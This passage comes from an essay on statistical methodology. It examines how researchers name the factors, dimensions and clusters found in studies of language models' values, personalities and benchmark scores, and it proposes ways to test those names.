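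The assignment may still be correct, because the nearest archetype depends on all ten scores, and a list of the three highest doesn't show how high they are or how they compare with other respondents' scores. But Gemini may be far from even its nearest archetype. Gemini is 1.505 from the human average, while the archetype is only 0.316 from that average. If 0.316 is the distance to the archetype's center, Gemini must be at least 1.19 from that center, more than twice the typical distance between people.

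Type labels can exaggerate the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the same top three values as Claude Opus 4.6, with the first two swapped, yet the study lists Sonnet as a Dynamic Challenger. The two models may differ more on the other seven values, but their top three don't justify such different labels.

### Evidence for clusters of models

The archetypes don't show that models form clusters, because every model is assigned a human archetype regardless of its position. Much of the concentration around Dynamic Challenger comes from one developer. Six of the ten models with that label are from OpenAI, and only four of the other 16 listed models share it.

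Models from the same developer are the most natural candidates for a real cluster. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios and found that developers differed systematically in how much weight their models put on values such as care, fairness and loyalty. But groups can have different averages and still overlap, like the two bell curves 2 standard deviations apart. Models from the same developer also differed by degree, with larger and more capable ones further from the human baseline. As reported earlier, pairs from the same developer agreed only slightly more than other pairs. Together, these results suggest that a developer's models tend to resemble each other but don't form a separate type.

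### Judgments made before naming

By the time a researcher looks for names, at least eight decisions have already shaped the groups:

1. **Which respondents to include.** Several versions of one model can make a dense region by themselves.
2. **Which items to ask.** Two models can be close on one set of moral questions and far apart on another.
3. **What each item measures.** Zhang and colleagues had five language models match survey items to values by majority vote. All five matched the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which covers the welfare of people close to us, seems a more obvious choice. Four of the five were also among the models whose values the study lists.
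4. **Which axes to use.** Differences that don't affect the ten human values can't separate anyone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scales designed for people may miss values specific to models.
5. **How to measure closeness.** This includes whether overall level counts and how to merge groups.
6. **How many groups to keep.** A tree offers every number from one to the number of respondents.
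7. **What to compare the result with.** Unrelated traits are much easier to beat than a smooth distribution with realistic correlations.
8. **Whether everyone must belong to a group.** Gerlach's team did not require this, but Zhang and colleagues gave every person and every listed model a type.

Even two options for each decision give 256 possible analyses. A researcher can run many of them and count how often each pair of models ends up in the same group. Pairs that stay together in nearly all of them are candidates for a real cluster, provided that simulated data without groups rarely produce such stable pairs. If membership changes with the merging rule or the number of groups, reporting each model's position on the original scales loses less information than assigning it to a group.

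## Does naming a dimension or cluster bring researcher bias back in?

A scaling program produces positions and loadings but no names. Researchers add names such as "responsible" or "civil rights" after looking at the items or respondents at each end of a dimension. Critics worry that these labels let a researcher's expectations back into an analysis that people value for excluding them.

### The argument and the reply

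A researcher can run NOMINATE without knowing what any of the votes were about. Chumacero (2026), in *Building an Archetype*, calls this a key advantage of such methods, because nobody has to classify thousands of proposals by hand. But the resulting dimensions have no meaning until someone assigns one.

The person who names a dimension or cluster has to choose from words they already know, often from an existing theory. Most readers then remember the name, forget the loadings, and draw conclusions from what the word normally means. On this argument, the researcher's expectations largely determine what people learn from the calculation, even though they play no part in it.

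The usual reply is that researchers choose the names after the analysis, too late to bias its results. Maimon and colleagues named the eight factors in their study of ability tests, and they note that the labels don't affect the factors, loadings or scores. If they had numbered the factors instead, every prediction would be the same. A critic who dislikes a name can look at the loadings and propose a better one without collecting new data.

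This reply is correct for items that were part of the analysis. In the five-model example, we could call the first dimension "honesty" or "strictness about lying" without changing the 25 predicted answers. But the loading of a new item is unknown, so people tend to guess it from the name. "Honesty" suggests that model A would admit its own mistakes, while "strictness about lying" suggests only that it would condemn other lies.

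The argument that naming brings researcher bias back in goes too far in one respect, because the researcher's expectations were never entirely absent. Someone chose the models, questions and method before the program ran. Naming adds another judgment, which readers notice more than the earlier ones.

### What a name can't establish

The tutorial *Latent Variables* describes a common mistake called the naming fallacy, which is to assume that a factor is the concept it has been associated with. Its example is a principal component of census tract data that looks like socioeconomic status but might only reflect population. In a value profile, a dimension that comes from differences in models' comprehension, release date or tendency to agree could easily be named after a value.

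Another mistake is to treat the name as an explanation. *A Non-mediational Approach to Emotions and Feelings* gives the example of someone who stays in bed for days. We call this depression, and then say that the person stays in bed because of depression, although staying in bed was our evidence for it. Similarly, a reader might say that an agent writes politely because it is responsible, when its polite writing earned it a high score for responsibility.

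*ADHD and reification* traces this habit back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who described a tendency to believe that "whatever received a name must be an entity or thing". Factor analysis encourages this tendency. VanderWeele writes in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* that researchers often interpret each factor as a single real variable with its own effects, which the statistics have not established.

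### Tom Swift's metal boxes

We can rarely check the name of a dimension or cluster against the truth, because we usually don't know what produced the data. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, avoided this problem by inventing data with a known origin. In his story, an analyst named Tom Swift receives 63 solid metal boxes and wants a short way to classify them. Swift knows factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics.

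Swift's staff take 11 measurements of each box. Five of them (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six through addition and multiplication. Swift runs a PCA, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, rotates them and interprets only loadings above 0.7. The three resulting factors explain 90.7% of the variance.

| Swift's name | Measurements with large loadings |
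|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length |
| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

The three factors summarize the boxes well, but their names would mislead anyone who tried to build a theory on them. "Compactness" mixes thickness and width with quantities calculated from them, and "intensity" combines a physical property with a price. When Swift adds nine more measurements, the factors become "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length". The new "intensity" also includes specific heat and molecular weight, so the same name covers a different set of measurements.

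Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's methods instead of factor analysis. His rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 is unreliable, and his rotation forced the factors to be uncorrelated. Armstrong had made every box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide, so the three dimensions correlate. Preacher and MacCallum analyzed a reconstruction of the data, allowed the factors to correlate, and kept four, which were clearly thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound.

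Better choices recovered three of the five known sources, which is a strong defense of factor analysis, but the fourth factor still merges the other two. Armstrong used only nine metals, including gold and silver, so a link between density and price could easily come from that short list. Naming the factor "intensity" would hide this, while "density and cost per pound" at least shows what it contains.

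The two publications also show how a name can end up describing the wrong end of a factor. Length loaded −0.95 on Armstrong's third factor, so "shortness" was a sensible name. Preacher and MacCallum reprinted the loading as +0.95 but kept the name, so in their table a longer box scores higher on "shortness". Reversing all the signs of a factor is mathematically harmless, but the name has to change with them.

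### Names for random numbers

Positions aren't always fixed before naming, either. Two of Preacher and MacCallum's tests suggested four factors and a third suggested at least three, and they chose the solution that was easiest to interpret. The 25-model questionnaire study also considered ease of interpretation when it settled on five factors. If a researcher prefers the solution that is easiest to name, naming influences both the number of factors and the positions on them.

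Factors can be easy to interpret even when the data have no real structure, so ease of interpretation is not a reliable guide. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) showed this in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*. Before the analysis, they labelled random numbers as ratings of supervisors by 50 employees on 20 traits. Nine factors explained 71% of the variance. They found these factors easy to name and could think of published studies that supported the result.

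One of these factors, which they named "fascism", had high negative loadings for "sensitive" and "democratic" and a high positive loading for "responsible". Three others had only one trait with a loading above 0.5, so each was named after that trait. By the formula given earlier, a table of random data this size should produce eigenvalues of up to about 2.7, so keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 was bound to include noise.

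Armstrong and Soelberg then looked at 46 published factor analyses in six journals. Thirty gave no measure of reliability, and 21 gave no measure of either reliability or validity. These papers are from the 1960s and aren't evidence about current practice, but the experiment with random numbers still shows that a plausible name is very weak evidence that a factor is real.

### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, the writer first described the second component as being good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at math. A colleague looked at it and said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

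The published weights allow a check of the first description. In a PCA the squared weights add up to 1, so they show how much each group of benchmarks contributes:

| Type of benchmark | Benchmarks with large weights | Direction | Share of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld, Factorio | Positive | 54% |
| Vision | VideoMME, VPCT | Negative | 20% |
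| Math | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Negative | 7% |
| All others | | | 19% |

"Good at agentic tasks" therefore has solid support, but "bad at math" depends on one benchmark. Two other math tests, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and a mock AIME competition, do not have large weights.

The names don't contradict each other, because one describes the columns of the table and the other describes the rows, but they suggest different things about new models. A model from another developer that was excellent at agentic tasks and poor at vision would score high on "Claudiness", while a new Claude model that was strong at vision could score low. The five top models date from 2024 and 2025, so the name may describe a period in Anthropic's work more than a lasting feature of its models.

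The component was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but the developer pattern is some evidence that it is real. If five developers had supplied equal numbers of models and scores on the component were random, the top five models would all come from one developer only about once in 600 times. PCA had no information about developers, so it did not select for this pattern.

This calculation treats the models as independent, which they aren't. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. If those were often models from the same developer, this step would have made each developer's models look more alike than their real scores did.

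The writer then used the name in a larger argument. They saw the component as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, and took it as admittedly weak evidence that "general capability" comes from developers improving many separate abilities at once rather than from one underlying ability. It would be hard to reach these conclusions from the seven benchmark weights without the name.

### An agent that says "please"

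Zhao and colleagues emphasize that they computed their six factors from behavior and named them only afterward. Agents that score high on the factor they called "responsible" write as if working alongside the reader, with words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". Agents at the low end write "I" and "actually" and sound more certain.

The factor measures wording, not conduct, but its name can lead readers to draw conclusions about conduct. Newer models score lower on the factor, and its correlation with task success is −0.31. A reader who sees only the name might conclude that responsible agents fail more often and that newer agents are less responsible. Interpreted using the loadings, the findings show that older models used more polite and collaborative wording and completed fewer tasks.

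The name can also lead readers to the wrong comparison. Zhao and colleagues matched the "responsible" factor with agreeableness in the Big Five, because agreeable people are cooperative and polite. A reader who saw only the name would probably have chosen conscientiousness, which they describe as making plans and following through. *Beyond redundancy* calls this error the jingle fallacy, an old term for assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. The name "talkative" could mislead readers in a similar way, since that factor measures whether an agent writes in full sentences, not how much it writes.

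The reply to the critics works well here because Zhao and colleagues published the loadings and explained what each factor measures. Anyone can rename "responsible" as "addresses the reader politely" without changing a score. But the correction will help only people who read past the introduction, which calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most responsible model.

### Ghosts, hives and teenagers

Lu and colleagues named the components in their map of characters by hand, after looking at which roles were most and least similar to each one. They labeled the ends of the first component "role-playing" and "assistant-like". Unlike most post hoc labels, these were then tested in ways that could have shown they were wrong. The default assistant was near one end of the component, which need not have been the case if the labels were wrong.

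Lu and colleagues also changed the models' activations directly. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still identifying as an AI. When they pushed the activations slightly away from the assistant end, the models more often took on the role completely. Pushing further produced a mystical or theatrical style. The experiment used the Assistant Axis, but in a comparison, the first component worked about equally well.

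These results support the name, though "professional versus fantastical" would also fit the roles at the two ends. Lu and colleagues warn that the first component in another model might not be an assistant axis. They recommend computing the axis directly from the default character, which removes the need to find and name a component.

The second component's name is less secure. Lu and colleagues describe this component in Qwen and Llama as running from "collective" to "individual". In both models, the collective end includes swarm, hive and egregore (a kind of group mind), which fits the name, and the other end includes teenager, amateur and procrastinator. These are individuals, but so are surgeons and judges. The same lists would also fit "superhuman" versus "all too human", or "abstract" versus "immature".

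The rival names could be tested with other roles. A hermit, for instance, should be far toward the individual end if the current name is right, but not if the component is about immaturity. Lu and colleagues put question marks after the names they gave the third component, such as "empathetic" to "blunt" in Qwen, which is a simple way to show readers how much confidence to place in a name.

### Civil rights since 2007

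Aldahoul and colleagues scaled language models together with members of Congress. They named the second axis by convention rather than from their own data, writing that it is "typically interpreted" as civil rights and social justice. That interpretation comes mainly from the period from about 1940 to 1970, when civil rights split the Democrats.

The study covers votes since January 2007, long after that division had faded. By 2010, a second dimension added almost nothing to the description of Senate voting. The axis might now separate party loyalists from rebels, or reflect votes in which both extremes oppose the middle. It could still concern civil rights, but the older research isn't evidence that it does.

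The language models may have helped create the axis. If none of the 42 models abstained, they cast 42 votes on each bill and members of Congress cast at most 535, so the models cast at least 7% of the total. When legislators differ very little on a second dimension, a group of this size that votes unlike either party could determine the axis's direction. A better name might then be "language models against legislators". The models may have voted differently because, for example, they had no party leaders to obey or voted yes more readily.

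The description of the axis is also inconsistent. Aldahoul and colleagues write that its positive end represents conservative attitudes toward civil rights. They then report that most models are "well above" the Republicans on this axis, and conclude that the models are very liberal on civil rights. But if the positive end is conservative, models above the Republicans should be the most conservative respondents in the study. At least one of the paper's statements is wrong, and NOMINATE cannot show which, because the direction of its axes is arbitrary.

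The conclusion that models are more liberal on civil rights than most Democrats therefore isn't established. To test it, a researcher could scale the legislators alone, keep the resulting second dimension fixed and place the models on it. The votes with the largest weights on that dimension would show whether it concerns civil rights. A few votes with an obvious direction, such as one on voting rights, would show which end is liberal.

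### How to check a name

A name is a claim about what the items on a dimension have in common, so researchers can test it. *Some Cautions Concerning the Application of Causal Modeling Methods* (Cliff, 1983) warns that after-the-fact analyses are not tests of models. If someone chooses a name after seeing all the loadings, it will naturally fit them, so testing it requires some items that person hasn't seen.

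One check is to have people name a dimension blind, each from half the items. In the invented study of 40 models and 200 items, the researcher splits the items at random into two halves of 100. Several people each see one half with its loadings and suggest a name. They don't know the hypothesis, the other suggestions or which models are at each end. If people who saw different halves choose similar names, the name doesn't depend on a handful of striking items. Another group could see only the models at each end, which would reveal cases like "Claudiness", where the models and the items suggest different names. The main weakness is that people from one field share a vocabulary, so five political scientists might all write "civil rights" out of habit.

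**Predicting unseen loadings.** The researcher estimates the models' positions on the dimension from the first half of the items, then computes how each item in the second half correlates with those positions, which is the item's loading. New judges see only the dimension's name and, say, 20 of the second-half items, and predict whether each loading is positive or negative. A judge guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But if most of the loadings are positive, a judge could do well by always answering "positive", so it is better to have judges also estimate the size of each loading and to correlate their estimates with the real values.

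This test can also compare names by giving one group of judges "responsible" and another "addresses the reader politely". The name that leads to better predictions is the better description. The comparison needs items on which the two groups would make different predictions. Both groups would expect the model to say "thank you", but only the group given "responsible" would expect it to report its own mistakes. Chumacero makes a similar point that votes on a proposal every ideology would support can't distinguish between ideologies.

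In an intruder test, judges see five items with high loadings on a dimension and one with a loading near zero, in random order, and try to pick out the one that doesn't belong. A guess is right one time in six, so 30 independent guesses would include 10 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time. The test shows whether the items have something recognizable in common, but not whether the dimension's name is right. Judges could easily pick out "never" from among "please", "thanks", "you" and "we", yet "responsible" would still be a poor name for those four.

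Similar phrasing can also make intruders too easy to find. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) argues that items may share a factor because they use similar words, not because they involve the same psychological process. The unseen items should therefore include some that express the same idea in different words.

The format of a questionnaire can also mislead people who name factors. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), the first factor in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's personality answers consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, for which agreement counts against the trait. Someone who read only the wording might have invented a trait to connect them. Anyone naming a factor should therefore know how each item was scored.

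A researcher can test the naming process by extracting components from a shuffled table, as in parallel analysis, and mixing them with the real ones without telling the namers which are which. If the namers label the random components just as easily and confidently, their confidence is no evidence for the real ones. Armstrong and Soelberg's nine names would have seemed plausible at this stage but failed to predict unseen loadings. A harder control uses the real dimensions after a random rotation, since every rotation fits the data equally well. If names for the rotated axes predict loadings as well as the study's names do, there is little reason to prefer the study's names.

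Studies that name a dimension should publish its loadings with the name. Preacher and MacCallum recommend reporting every loading, including the small ones, and its standard error. Swift reported only those above 0.7. In the reconstructed data, the surface area of a box had a loading of 0.80 on "compactness" and 0.59 on "shortness", so readers of Swift's table would have seen only its link with compactness. Studies should also state which end of each dimension is positive and give an example item for each end.

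*Illusory Essences* suggests that psychologists consider unfamiliar labels, because words such as "intelligence" seem well defined even when scientists haven't agreed on a definition. A label like "linguistic factor 2" is unlikely to mislead readers, but few would remember it. A plain description such as "polite, collaborative wording" seems a good compromise.

Cluster names need the same checks and one more, in which judges see an individual member's profile without its label and choose among the cluster names. If judges can't match a model to "Conventional Authority" more often than chance, the name may fit the cluster's average but shouldn't be applied to that model.

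### Language models as namers

Some researchers now leave the naming to a language model. Maimon and colleagues gave a model short summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings on each factor, partly to reduce the bias of individual researchers. *FactorFlow* (2026), a program for exploring factor analyses, sends a language model each item's name, its wording and the sign of its loading, and the model returns a name and description for the factor. The prompt doesn't include the size of the loading, so an item that barely belongs to the factor can look as important as one that defines it.

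A language model has two advantages for naming. It has no information about which result the researcher hopes for unless the prompt reveals it, and it can quickly name hundreds of random halves and shuffled components. People would rarely name enough of them to run all of the checks above.

But a language model can bring its own bias to the naming. Its training data includes a great deal of psychology and political science, so it may recognize a familiar questionnaire and return the textbook name instead of describing the loadings. In *FactorFlow*, the user also still chooses the language model and its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, and could keep trying until it produces a name they like.

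Asking the same model many times doesn't solve the problem. By the formula for effective sample size given earlier, if 80% of the variance in its names comes from habits that persist from run to run, 20 runs are worth only

$$\frac{20}{1+19\times 0.8}\approx 1.2$$

independent opinions. Close agreement between runs would show that the model is consistent, not that the name is right.

Chumacero's study offers some evidence that the choice of language model matters. It reverses the usual order by choosing the names first. Language models read proposals from Chile's Constitutional Convention of 2021–22 and predicted how eight ideological types, such as a socialist or a conservative, would vote on each. Chumacero then measured how often each real member agreed with each type over 4,609 votes.

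The language models consistently recovered the left-wing types, but their versions of the right-wing types differed more. Chumacero notes that this fits earlier evidence of political leanings in chatbots. The differences became small after Chumacero kept only the votes on which the types were predicted to disagree, although one model remained less accurate about the right. A language model's version of "conservative" can therefore be biased, but well-chosen items can reveal the bias and reduce its effect considerably.

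Starting with names also only moves the researcher's judgment earlier, because someone has to decide what counts as conservative. A close match with the main voting dimension is not enough to validate that definition. Chumacero also recovered the left-right order very well from the voting records of the most extreme members, without any information about what the proposals said.

Bias can also enter when language models name the dimensions of language models' values. If Claude models were at one end of an axis and GPT models at the other, a namer from either family might describe its own end more favorably, calling it "principled", for example, where the other would call it "rigid". Researchers can easily test for this by reversing the signs, hiding the models' identities, and collecting names from people and from several developers' models. They can then keep the names that best predict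 unseen loadings, whoever proposed them.
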